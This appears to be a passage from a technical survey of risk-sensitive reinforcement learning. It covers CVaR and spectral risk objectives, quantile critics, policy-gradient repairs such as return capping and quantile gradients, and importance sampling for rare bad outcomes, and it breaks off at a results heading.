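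The QR-DQN paper proves that, for a fixed policy and a table of quantiles, each sweep shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. The guarantee does not extend to a policy that improves during learning, because two policies with the same mean return can have very different return distributions. On Atari games, QR-DQN's median score was 33% higher than C51's, although it still chose actions by their mean return.

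CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) builds its method on this identity. CVaR can therefore be estimated by averaging the lowest αN of N quantile outputs. With 50 outputs, that is ten at α = 20% but only two and a half at α = 5%. Fixed levels can also miss rare, large losses. An accident that lowers the return by 1,000 points in 0.5% of episodes lowers the CVaR at α = 5% by roughly 0.005 × 1,000/0.05 = 100 points, but it hardly moves any of the 50 quantiles because the lowest is at the 1% level.

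### Keeping the quantiles in order

A network can estimate a 10% quantile that is higher than its 20% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. Statisticians have known about this problem, called quantile crossing, since the early 1980s. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces it to fitting each level separately from few observations, and warns that it can lead to the wrong action. Crossing can also make a policy's CVaR look safer than it would if the network's outputs were sorted, because the average of the ten outputs labelled lowest is never below the average of the ten smallest values.

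Luo and Delage prevent crossing through the design of the network. With f₁ to f_N as its raw outputs, they set

v₁ = f₁ and vᵢ = v₁ + softplus(f₂) + … + softplus(fᵢ),

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is always positive. Each quantile is then the previous one plus a positive increment. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, start from the mean of the quantiles instead of the lowest one and learn the gaps around it.

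Quantile estimates can be in the right order and still be inaccurate. Shen and colleagues prove that the error of their estimator shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate, but their bound is on the loss averaged over all quantile levels, which can be small even when the estimate of the lowest quantile is far off.

### The step-by-step shortcut

Given a return distribution for every action, it seems natural to choose the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR at each step. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) proposed this kind of rule in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their network takes the level τ as an input and outputs the matching quantile. Averaging the output over random τ between 0 and 1 gives the mean, and drawing τ between 0 and α instead gives CVaR without any other change to the algorithm.

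Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that this rule can miss both the static and the nested optimum. The following game combines the ideas of their two counterexamples, with α = 30%. A player can leave with 4 points or play. A player who plays first flips a coin for 0 or 60 points, then chooses between a cautious bet, which gives 2 or 20 points with equal probability, and a bold bet, which gives 0 or 60 with equal probability.

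| Plan | Possible returns | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Play, then bet cautiously | 2, 20, 62, 80 (25% each) | 5 | 2 |
| Play, then bet boldly | 0 (25%), 60 (50%), 120 (25%) | 10 | 0 |

The shortcut leads to the middle plan, which is not the best under either objective. At the second step, the worst 30% of outcomes give 0 points under the bold bet and 2 under the cautious bet, so the player bets cautiously. At the first step, leaving gives 4 points, while playing and then betting cautiously has a CVaR of (0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 20)/0.3 = 5, so the player plays.

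For static risk, the shortcut goes wrong at the second step. The worst 30% of all episodes come from the half that won nothing on the coin flip, so they make up 60% of that half. Over the worst 60% of outcomes, the bold bet averages 10 and the cautious bet 5. For nested risk, the shortcut goes wrong at the first step, where the player should value the cautious bet at 2 and leave. The shortcut instead uses the full distribution of the total, so it judges the consequences of later actions by a different criterion from the one it used to choose them. A Markov policy could have achieved the static optimum in this game, because that optimum needs no memory of the coin flip.

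The shortcut spread because it only requires averaging the critic's existing outputs differently, with no extra state or second optimisation. Muni and colleagues list works that used it from 2018 to 2024, the latest of them two years after the proof. People may also have kept using it because the error is hard to see. Training still produces a policy, often a more cautious one, and few benchmarks have a known CVaR optimum to compare it with.

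Lim and Malik kept one distribution per state and action but changed how the agent chooses actions. Their agent minimises the expected shortfall, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, with a threshold that starts at the VaR. If the optimal policy is unique and Markov, and the critic already represents that policy's distributions, this rule reproduces the policy. Whether training reaches those distributions from an arbitrary start is an open question.

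In a test problem with three decisions, the agent chose each time between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The best fixed plan takes the riskier reward every time once α exceeds about 63%, because independent noise partly cancels over several steps. The shortcut avoids the riskier reward at the last decision until α reaches 83%. Lim and Malik's rule had a better CVaR than the shortcut at every level they tested. It also did better on options trading with real share prices, especially at low α. On the Atari game Asterix, at α = 25%, the shortcut had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than ordinary training, in a test with only three random seeds. Luo and Delage left Lim and Malik's method out of their comparisons, noting that it had not worked very well in an earlier study.

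### Spectral risk and a two-loop repair

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, put the running total back into the state and widen the objective beyond CVaR. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles,

ρ(R) = ∫ φ(u) q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where q(u) is the u-quantile of the return. The weights φ(u) are non-negative, never increase with u and integrate to 1, so bad outcomes count at least as much as good ones. CVaR has weight 1/α on levels up to α and zero above. Mean-CVaR mixes the mean, with weight ω, and CVaR, with weight 1 − ω. At α = 20% and ω = 20%, each quantile in the worst fifth has weight 4.2 and every other quantile 0.2. Good outcomes therefore still influence training, whereas pure CVaR ignores them.

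For a spectral measure, a concave function h of the return takes the place of the threshold y in the CVaR formula, and

ρ(R) = max over h of { E[h(R)] + a term that depends only on h and φ }.

For any fixed policy, the best h has a closed form. Let qᵢ be the policy's quantile at level τᵢ, as seen from the start of the episode, and let Δᵢ be the drop in φ across the i-th of N equal slices, with the last slice including the drop to zero at u = 1. Then, approximately,

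h(x) = Σ Δᵢ [ τᵢqᵢ + min(0, x − qᵢ) ].

The function h is continuous and piecewise linear, and it is steepest for the lowest returns. Its slope at a return x is the weight φ at x's quantile level in the current distribution. For CVaR, only one Δᵢ is nonzero, and h reduces to the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev with y near the current VaR.

Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop holds h fixed and improves the policy on a state that also contains the discounted reward so far, k, and the current discount, c. They start at 0 and 1, and after each reward r, k becomes k + cr and c becomes γc. A distributional critic with 50 quantiles estimates the remaining return G, and the actor maximises

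E[h(k + cG)] / c.

The term k + cG is the total measured from the start of the episode, so an outcome gets the same weight at whatever step the agent evaluates it. To limit overestimation, the method trains two critics and forms the targets from the one with the lower risk-adjusted value.

The outer loop takes the return distribution for the initial state from the critic and recomputes h, which it did every 500 steps in the experiments. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) had already used the closed form in a value-based method. Adding an actor makes continuous actions practical. A million steps of online training took one to two hours on a desktop with a consumer graphics card.

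Four versions differ in the actor and in where the data come from:

- AC-SRM has a stochastic policy and learns online. It makes actions more likely when their risk-adjusted value exceeds the policy's average.
- TD3-SRM extends TD3, an off-policy method with a deterministic actor. Its update multiplies each quantile's gradient by the matching weight φ.
- OAC-SRM learns offline, from a fixed dataset with no further interaction. It imitates the recorded actions with weight exp(A/λ), where A is the risk-adjusted advantage and λ sets how closely the policy follows the data.
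- TD3BC-SRM is the deterministic offline version. It adds a penalty for moving away from the recorded action.

The offline versions stay close to the data because a critic can badly overrate actions missing from the dataset, and no new experience comes in to correct the error.

For finite tables, Moghimi and Ku prove that the inner loop converges to the best policy for the current h and that the alternation never lowers the objective. But the alternation can get stuck, like a local search over y, and it does so in the coin-flip game. If the player starts with the plan to leave, the VaR is 4. Leaving has a smaller average shortfall below 4 than any other plan, so the alternation keeps it. If the player starts with the cautious plan, the VaR is 20. The average shortfall below 20 is 4.5 for the cautious plan, 5 for the bold one and 16 for leaving, so the alternation keeps the cautious plan.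 Exact alternation does not reach the bold plan from either start, although the bold plan's CVaR is at least twice that of either starting plan. For a general spectral measure, a global search would have to range over functions instead of single numbers.

### Results in trading, HIV treatment and robotics

Moghimi and Ku compared their methods with three that use the shortcut: the online soft actor-critic DSAC and the offline methods ORAAC and CODAC. They trained each method with five random seeds and scaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

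In a simulated market whose price tends to return to its long-term mean, TD3-SRM and DSAC reached a similar CVaR at α = 20%, but TD3-SRM earned more on average. The same task gave the cleanest test of the shortcut, because the other comparisons, with DSAC, ORAAC and CODAC, also change the underlying algorithm. In this test, TD3 ran with exponentially declining weights, once with the static objective and once with the shortcut. The shortcut made the policy more conservative and lowered its return when the scoring moved from the tail towards the mean.

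That difference matters in the HIV simulator, where the agent sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days and the drugs' effectiveness varies randomly. Using Mean-CVaR with α = 10% and ω = 40%, TD3-SRM had a mean of 100 and a CVaR of 54, against 88 and 31 for DSAC. AC-SRM optimises the same sound static objective as TD3-SRM, but because it is a weaker learner, its mean was only 55 and its CVaR 16. That CVaR was still higher than the 11 of its risk-neutral version.

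The robot tasks are three standard simulations with random penalties added. In HalfCheetah, each step at which the robot runs too fast has a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty. Walker2D and Hopper have random penalties of 30 and 50 points, respectively, for tilting too far. The risk-sensitive methods used Mean-CVaR with α = 20% and ω = 20%. The table shows CVaR scores at α = 20%, except for HIV treatment, where α is 10%. For the offline tasks, the last column gives the better of ORAAC and CODAC.

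| Task | TD3 with static spectral risk | Risk-neutral TD3 | Step-by-step shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, online | 93 | 76 | 70 |
| Hopper, online | 99 | 95 | 47 |
| Walker2D, online | 94 | 67 | 27 |
| HIV treatment, offline | 44 | 37 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah, offline | 39 | 43 | 19 |
| Hopper, offline | 43 | 57 | 27 |
| Walker2D, offline | 82 | 70 | 6 |

The static versions beat the shortcut methods in every row, but so does TD3 with no risk measure. In the offline HIV task, the choice of base algorithm accounts for 26 points of the 33-point gap between the static method and CODAC. DSAC was weak on Hopper and Walker2D even without the shortcut, with CVaR scores of 53 and 31. DSAC's critic also mixes returns with a bonus for random behaviour, and Moghimi and Ku point out that applying a risk measure to that bonus makes no sense.

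Comparing the first two columns shows more fairly what static risk adds. Online, the CVaR rises clearly on two robots but only slightly on Hopper. Offline, it rises on HIV treatment and Walker2D but falls on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The HalfCheetah difference is inconclusive because the results vary too much across seeds.

### Too little data in the tail

Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the lowest quantiles explain the offline losses. Spectral measures give the most weight to these quantiles, which are estimated from the least data. If returns follow a normal distribution, an estimate of the 1% quantile from independent samples has about three times the standard error of an estimate of the median, and heavier tails widen the gap. Bootstrapped targets let states share information, but they cannot make up for rare events that are missing from the recorded transitions.

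An online agent can return to a state and collect more experience, though a cautious agent may stop visiting the states where its estimates matter most. A fixed dataset gains no new samples. If it contains 100 transitions that start near some state, the estimate of the 1% quantile there depends on about one of them. Fitting a curve to the tail and extrapolating can get more from the same data, but it requires assumptions about the tail's shape.

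The team's portfolio experiment shows how unstable this can make training. They recorded an agent trading a US share fund, a gold fund and cash on prices from 2005 to 2020, and trained TD3BC-SRM on those records. On prices from the following four years, pure CVaR at α = 20% had an average CVaR score of 33, compared with 1 for the risk-neutral method, but the standard deviation across seeds was 41. Giving the mean a weight of 20% lowered the average score slightly, to 31, and cut the standard deviation to 16.

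## Policy gradients that target the worst episodes

A critic's estimate of the tail of the return distribution is only as accurate as its own bootstrapped targets. Policy gradient methods can instead run whole episodes, measure the returns and adjust the policy directly, without a critic. The worst returns in a batch are then ones the agent actually received.

### The gradient of CVaR

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. For the mean return, the policy gradient is

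∇E[R] = E[ (R − b) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. Moving θ along ∇ log π(a|s) makes action a more likely in state s. The update therefore reinforces actions from episodes that return more than the baseline b and discourages actions from the others. Any constant b gives the same gradient on average, though a good choice reduces the noise. The transition probabilities drop out because they don't depend on θ.

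Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the matching formula for CVaR. Suppose the return has a density f(z), and let v be its VaR. Both depend on θ. With all integrals running up to v, the definitions are

∫ f(z) dz = α and CVaR = (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz.

A change in θ alters the density and also moves the boundary v. Differentiating both equations gives

0 = ∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(v)∇v

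∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + v f(v)∇v ].

The first line says that f(v)∇v equals −∫ ∇f(z) dz. Substituting this into the second line leaves

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (z − v) ∇f(z) dz.

Since ∇f = f ∇log f, the right-hand side is an average over the worst α of outcomes. Tamar and colleagues extend the result from a single random number to whole episodes, where the sum over actions takes the place of ∇log f:

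∇CVaR = E[ (R − v) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) | R ≤ v ].

The baseline now has to be VaR, because this term accounts for the movement of the boundary. Applying the ordinary formula to the worst episodes without a baseline can make those episodes more likely, because every retained episode gets a positive weight if all returns are positive.

In practice, the algorithm sorts a batch of N episodes from lowest to highest return and uses the return at position αN (rounded up) to estimate VaR. Each episode with a return at or below this estimate gets the weight (return − VaR)/(αN), and the others get zero. The table shows a batch of ten episodes from the Guarded Maze at α = 30%, with the same step counts as before.

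| Rank | What happened | Return | Shortfall below VaR | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short route, toll of 68 | −60 | 40 | −13.3 |
| 2 | Never reached the target | −32 | 12 | −4 |
| 3 | Short route, toll of 28 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–5 | Long route | −4 | none | discarded |
| 6–10 | Short route, no guard | 8 | none | discarded |

The update makes the actions of the first episode much less likely and those of the second somewhat less likely. The third episode is at the boundary, so its weight is zero. Weights are never positive, so the update never directly reinforces any actions. The probability it takes from bad actions goes to all the alternatives, whether or not they lead to the target.

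The gradient estimate is biased because the VaR estimate comes from the same batch, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum if the batches slowly grow. They tested it on Tetris at α = 5% with batches of 1,000, where clearing four lines at once scored 16 and clearing a single line scored 1. The CVaR policy had a somewhat lower average score but a better tail. The largest change was that it avoided deep wells, which are narrow gaps that can lead to a large score but raise the height of the pile.

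### Blindness to success

At α = 30%, the long route is the best strategy in the maze, but the update uses neither of the two examples of it in the batch above. The CVaR gradient discards high-return episodes whether the return came from good luck or good actions. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

Discarding episodes also makes the gradient noisier. At α = 5%, only 20 of 400 episodes remain in the batch. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the effective sample size of a CVaR estimate at αN and notes that the true gradient does not shrink as the tail becomes less probable. Offsetting the extra noise from a smaller α therefore takes about 1/α times as many episodes.

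The gradient can also vanish. An untrained agent in the maze mostly wanders until it has lost the maximum of 32 points. Greenberg and colleagues found that under the standard method, the agent reached neither the target nor the guard in up to 90% of episodes, so all these episodes had the same low return. At α = 5%, VaR then equals that return, every retained episode has a shortfall of zero, and the update is zero even if the other 10% of episodes are flawless.

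Their theorem shows how hard it is to get out. They say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if all its quantiles up to level β are equal. If β is greater than α, the gradient stays at zero unless the estimated VaR of some batch lies above the barrier. The probability that this happens within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

An escape requires fewer than αN episodes in a batch to land on the barrier, but each episode lands there with probability at least β. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean, limits the chance of this in one batch to the exponential term. The policy doesn't change until an escape happens, so the same bound applies to each update, and the chance of an escape within n updates is at most n times that term. With N = 400, α = 5% and β = 25%, about 100 episodes should land on the barrier, and an escape needs fewer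 than 20. The exponent is −32, and the bound over a million updates is about 10⁻⁸.

The policy can escape only through an error in the estimated quantile, so a larger batch, which makes the estimate more accurate, makes escape less likely. The theorem covers only the update without a bonus for random behaviour. Such a bonus would still move the policy, but the CVaR gradient would not determine the direction.

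Tamar and colleagues' theory assumes continuous returns, which never tie exactly. They suggested adding a little noise to discrete returns and saw no problem in Tetris, where returns are discrete. But they started from a policy that ordinary training had already improved, so the test provides little evidence about starting from scratch. At a barrier, added noise restores a gradient only on the scale of the noise.

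Greenberg and colleagues instead start training at α = 100% and gradually lower α, and they also use a special method for sampling episodes. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) object that the policy can get stuck at the risk-neutral solution when the cautious one is very different.

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, replace the sharp cut-off with weights that fall smoothly from the worst episode to the best. In their cautious setting, the weight is about 2.0 at the 5% quantile, 0.88 at the median and 0.39 at the 95% quantile. On Safety Gym tasks, cautious weights lowered the cost and raised the total reward. However, the objective is no longer CVaR. Restoring a sharp cut-off at α would not fix this, because their basic formula doesn't subtract VaR, and Tamar and colleagues showed that this version is inconsistent.

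### Borrowing from a risk-neutral policy

The following four methods keep CVaR as the goal and try to learn from the episodes that the standard gradient throws away. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, build the policy from two parts:

π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s).

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w on the worst episodes. Implicit Q-learning, a method for learning from stored data, trains πⁿ on all episodes so far. πⁿ soon learns to reach the target, so the worst returns rise and begin to differ, which makes the CVaR gradient nonzero again.

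The method assumes that caution is needed only in some states. On an empty motorway, for instance, a cautious driver can drive like anyone else. Luo and colleagues found that, in a maze, w was high only near the start, where the agent picks its route. After that, both kinds of agent head for the target.

The mixture performs poorly when the risk-neutral and cautious policies take opposite actions. Mead and colleagues tested it on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with a 70-point bonus and a large random reward for landing on the right. The risk-neutral policy lands on the right and the cautious one on the left, and the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy. Luo and colleagues report that using a fully trained neural network for πⁿ often led to a suboptimal cautious policy, so they train both parts together. The adjustable part still learns from only a fraction α of each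 batch.

### Predicting which episodes will end badly

Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, keep every episode but weight the cost of each step. The weight Qₜ at step t is the probability, judged right after that step, that the episode will end up among the worst fraction α of episodes. If a step costs 10 and the episode then has a 30% chance of ending up in that fraction, the step counts as a cost of 3, however the episode turns out. Two episodes that begin identically therefore have the same weighted costs for the steps they share, even if only one of them ends badly.

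The weights leave the objective unchanged. With C for the total cost and y for its VaR, a continuous cost satisfies

α · CVaR(C) = E[ 1{C ≥ y} · C ] = E[ Σ QₜCₜ ],

where 1{C ≥ y} is 1 for an episode in the tail and 0 otherwise. Replacing this indicator by its conditional probability doesn't change the average. For a Markov policy, Qₜ depends only on the time, the next state and the running total relative to y, so a network can learn it from past episodes as an ordinary prediction task.

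An action affects both later costs and the chance that the whole episode ends in the tail. A gradient formula that treats the weights as fixed leaves out the second effect. Kim and Min add correction terms for it, with a strength set by the user. They used a strength of 0.3 in one experiment and 0 in the other.

The first experiment used a continuous version of blackjack with a single policy parameter, at α = 10%. At the CVaR-optimal parameter value, the variance of the gradient estimate was 6.7, compared with 24.7 for the method of Tamar and colleagues, and the parameter reached its optimum faster. In the second experiment, a strategy for trading pairs of shares earned a higher cumulative return on real prices than the alternatives did. Neither experiment shows whether a network can predict tail membership well in a large state space.

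### Capping the return

Mead and colleagues keep all episodes but cap each return R at y, so the agent maximises E[min(R, y)]. This equals y − E[(y − R)₊], so for a fixed y, maximising it is the same as minimising the expected shortfall in Bäuerle and Ott's construction. If y is the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, every policy that solves the capped problem is CVaR-optimal. Episodes above the cap now contribute to learning because they score better than those below it. In the maze batch with a cap of −4, the five unguarded trips and the two long-route trips all score −4, and the update reinforces all seven relative to the other three.

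To give credit at each step, the method tracks the running total K and pays

min(K + r, y) − min(K, y)

for a reward r. Without discounting, this is exactly the dense reward that Muni and colleagues put into their Bellman operator. Their margin is z = K − y, and

min(0, z + r) − min(0, z) = min(K + r, y) − min(K, y),

because writing z as K − y lowers both terms on the left by y, and the difference stays the same. In the earlier example with a threshold of −10, capping gives the same payments of 0, −2 and −6. With discounting, these payments no longer add up to the capped return, as Luo and Delage note. Dividing the margin by γ after each step, as Muni and colleagues do, would fix this.

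Muni and colleagues solve for all thresholds at once, while the capping method of Mead and colleagues follows a single estimate, moving the cap part of the way towards the current policy's VaR after every batch. This is much like the alternation that got stuck in the coin-flip game, and their proof does not rule out the same outcome here.

A moving cap also brings back the vanishing gradient. If most episodes return −32 and no episode does worse, VaR is −32, so every capped return is −32 and the policy can't learn from them. The method therefore needs a minimum cap. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe choice, since it can't exceed the optimal CVaR, which can't exceed the optimal policy's VaR. Mead and colleagues usually set the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

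The experiments compared capping with the original CVaR gradient and with a stronger version that applies PPO to the worst episodes. In a betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximises the average but loses everything in 74% of games. At α = 20%, capping had the best CVaR, while the agent trained with the original gradient learned to bet almost nothing. In a harder Guarded Maze, where step penalties no longer stop at 32, all six capping runs found the long route at α = 5%. Of the six PPO runs, two found it, one took the short route and three never reached the target. No run with the original gradient reached the target.

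These results depend on the minimum cap, and no single rule for setting it worked on every task. The true VaR of the optimal policy worked best in the betting game but badly in both mazes, where it led the agent to take the short route. A lower cap made the agent indifferent to path length at first, which gave it time to discover the long route. On LunarLander, the do-nothing minimum was unreliable, so the team used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 extra steps to train.

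### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage maximise

ω · CVaR + (1 − ω) · (average VaR over levels from 0 to α),

which equals CVaR for every ω because that average is CVaR itself. The two terms differ only in how one estimates their gradients. The first uses the method of Tamar and colleagues. The second uses a quantile critic v(s,β), which estimates the β-quantile of the remaining return and learns from every episode.

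Each episode starts with a level β drawn at random between 0 and α. If the critic's β-quantile at the start is −20, then −20 is the target for the episode. After a reward of −1, the target for the rest is −19 (ignoring discounting), and the new β is the lowest level at which the critic's estimate for the next state reaches −19. The score of an action is

β − P( r + γG′ < v(s,β) ),

where G′ is a random draw from the critic's distribution for the next state. At β = 10%, an action that leaves a 4% chance of finishing below the target scores +0.06, and one that leaves a 25% chance scores −0.15. Good actions can therefore earn positive scores in successful episodes too, which addresses the blindness directly.

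The score measures how often an outcome misses the target but not by how much, so Luo and Delage keep the CVaR term to penalise catastrophes. It is an open question whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start. The critic they implemented had just ten quantiles, at levels of 5%, 15% and so on, so at α = 10% the second term could target only the 5% quantile. In two of their three tasks, ω fell from 0.5 to 0 during training, which by their formula removes the CVaR gradient, so only the quantile term drove the later updates.

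### How the repairs compare

Luo and Delage ran all four repairs and the original gradient with 10 random seeds and 20 episodes per update. They left out PPO's clipping so that it would not blur the comparison. The tasks were:

- **Maze**, α = 10%. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal. A cell on the short route adds noise with a standard deviation of 30.
- **LunarLander**, α = 20%. A successful landing on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 100.
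- **InvertedPendulum**, α = 20%. The agent earns 1 point per step for balancing a pole on a cart. To the right of a line near the centre, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 10.

In all three tasks the noise has mean zero.

| Method | Maze | LunarLander | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CVaR gradient | Learned no reasonable policy | Learned slowly | Learned slowly, but avoided the noise |
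| Mixture | Not tested | Slightly better than the original | Faster than the original, slower than the rest |
| Predicted tail membership | Improved, then collapsed | Learned no reasonable policy | High return, but often in the noise |
| Return capping | High return, but some seeds took the risky route | High return, but less often on the left | High return, but often in the noise |
| Quantile gradients | Quickly found the safe route | Nearly always landed on the left; best CVaR | High return and avoided the noise |

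The original gradient failed in the maze because of the flat tail. Luo and Delage attribute the prediction method's collapse to its predictor, which takes the running total as an input and may be hard for a network to learn. They describe the mixture as sensitive to its settings.

The quantile method did best on all three tasks, but the set-up put some of the methods it was compared with at a disadvantage. With 20 episodes and α = 10%, the sorting rule of Tamar and colleagues keeps two episodes, one of which is the boundary and has zero weight. The whole update therefore depends on a single episode, compared with about 50 in the Tetris experiment. In the maze, Luo and Delage fixed the cap at the optimal policy's VaR, which Mead and colleagues had found to work badly in mazes. Their maze networks also took only the agent's position as input, while Mead and colleagues include the running total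 in the state. Without the running total, neither the policy nor its value estimate can account for how close the agent is to the cap.

Two of the tasks also involve no trade-off between risk and mean return. The noise on LunarLander and InvertedPendulum has mean zero and comes with no bonus, so a policy that avoids it can have the best mean as well as the best CVaR. Mead and colleagues added their 70-point bonus for this reason. These two tasks show whether a method is sensitive to risk, but not whether it makes the right trade between risk and reward.

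### What a Markov policy gives up

Luo and Delage restrict the search to Markov policies, as do Kim and Min. Tamar and colleagues do the same in their experiments. Kim and Min argue that a sensible designer will already have put the important factors into the state. Luo and Delage prefer Markov policies because they are simpler and because a policy that tracks its target level is hard to learn reliably with neural networks.

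Restricting the search to Markov policies can make the best achievable CVaR much lower. In the earlier two-step example, the best Markov policy has a CVaR of 0, while the best policy overall has a CVaR of 1. Better gradient estimates can't fix this, because the search excludes the better policy.

Luo and Delage's three tasks cannot measure this loss. In the maze, the agent picks its route before anything random has happened. In the other two tasks, the gamble has mean zero, so taking it never reduces the expected shortfall, and the agent should avoid it whatever the running total. In the betting game, the right stake does depend on earlier wins and losses, but the ordinary state includes the number of tokens, which reveals the running total, so even a Markov policy can use it.

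For capping and predicted tail membership, the training code already computes the running total, and giving it to the policy requires only one more input. Learning to use that input is harder, and the collapse of Kim and Min's predictor in the maze suggests that this can fail even on a small problem.

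## Sampling and extrapolating rare bad outcomes

At α = 1%, the tail of a 400-episode batch contains only the four worst episodes. The standard CVaR gradient uses just three of them, because the episode at the tail's boundary has zero weight. Collecting 100 tail episodes per update would take 10,000 episodes. Importance sampling avoids this by making bad episodes more common during training and correcting for the change in sampling. Extreme value theory instead uses moderately bad episodes from ordinary sampling to estimate how bad the extreme ones would be.

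### Importance sampling and its weights

Importance sampling draws episodes from a distribution q instead of the true distribution p and multiplies each episode's contribution by the weight w = p/q. An episode that is ten times as likely under q as under p counts a tenth as much, so the weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of the average under p. This only requires that q can produce every relevant episode that p can.

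In the Guarded Maze, suppose every episode takes the short route, and the trainer raises the chance of a guard from 20% to 80% and the mean toll from 32 to 64. The toll then exceeds 95.9, the boundary of the worst 1%, in 0.8·e^(−95.9/64) = 17.9% of episodes, or 72 in a batch of 400 instead of four. An episode with toll t has weight 0.5·e^(−t/64), which is 0.11 at the boundary and lower for larger tolls, while an episode without a guard has weight 4. Because the weights are unequal, the 72 tail episodes are equivalent to about 54 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

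These weights stay moderate because the sampling changes the probabilities of only two random quantities per episode. If it changes the probabilities at every step, the weight is a product with one factor per step. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks one of two actions with equal probability, and the policy of interest always takes the first. Each step then contributes a factor of 2 if the data contain the first action and 0 otherwise. After 20 steps, about one episode in a million has a weight of about a million, and all the others have weight zero.

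Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proved that the mean squared error of importance sampling can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common remedy, does not remove the exponential growth in the worst case. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) weights individual state visits instead of whole episodes. That works for the average reward, but CVaR depends on which rewards occur together in one episode, and visit frequencies don't contain this information. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed that weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own step does not always reduce the variance for episodes of finite length.

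### Learning which conditions are bad

Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk), changes only the environment's conditions and leaves the agent's action probabilities alone. In the maze, the conditions are the guard's presence and the toll. A return can be low because conditions were bad or because the agent acted badly, so training should over-represent bad conditions but still include good actions. The same policy acts under the original and altered conditions, so its action probabilities cancel in the weight, leaving only the ratio of the conditions' probabilities.

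One update in the maze works as follows:

1. Run 400 episodes, 80 under the original conditions and 320 under the sampler's current ones.
2. Give each of the 320 its importance weight, clipped to between 1/5 and 5. The other 80 have weight 1.
3. Estimate the α-quantile of the return from the 80 original episodes, and the 20% quantile from the sampler's episodes. Select all episodes at or below the higher of the two.
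4. Set the sampler's new guard probability and mean toll to their weighted averages over the selected episodes.
5. Update the policy with the weighted CVaR gradient at the current risk level α′.

Step 4 is the cross-entropy method, an established technique for simulating rare events. It finds the distribution closest to the true tail within a chosen family. The 20% rule in step 3 lets the sampler approach the tail gradually, because each round concentrates on the worst fifth of the previous round's samples. In a test on uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, with the lowest 10% as the target, the sample mean fell to the target's mean of 0.05 within two rounds.

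The risk level tightens during training. At update m of M,

α′ = max{ α, 1 − (1 − α)·m/(0.8M) }.

With 250 updates and α = 5%, α′ is 52.5% at update 100 and reaches 5% at update 200. The high initial level prevents blindness to success. With the schedule alone, however, the agent learned to take the short route, and by the time α′ was low enough to penalize that choice, it had stopped trying the long one. The sampler alone failed in the same way as the standard gradient. Combining the schedule and the sampler worked because the agent saw successful long-route episodes early and evaluated the short route under heavy tolls.

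The 80 original episodes cover the whole range of conditions, in case a different condition becomes the dangerous one as the policy changes. They are also used to estimate the boundary, but this estimate is weak at small α. At α = 1%, for example, it is the worst of the 80 returns.

### How much a perfect sampler would gain

Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction α of episodes cuts the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its ordinary value. Such a sampler makes every tail episode 1/α times as likely, so every weight equals α. Let h be what one episode contributes to the ordinary estimate, and let g be the true gradient. The variance per episode changes from

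E[h²] − g² to α·E[h²] − g²,

and the second expression is at most α times the first. At α = 1%, a batch of 400 tail episodes is therefore at least as informative as 40,000 ordinary ones.

The proof assumes that the trainer knows the exact quantile and can sample exactly from the tail. A real sampler can only approximate the tail. For example, an exponential toll distribution always produces some small tolls, whatever its mean. Clipping the weights also distorts the correction. In the altered maze above, every toll beyond the 1% boundary has a weight below 1/5, so clipping would raise all these weights to 1/5 and give the largest tolls far too much influence.

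### Results on three tasks

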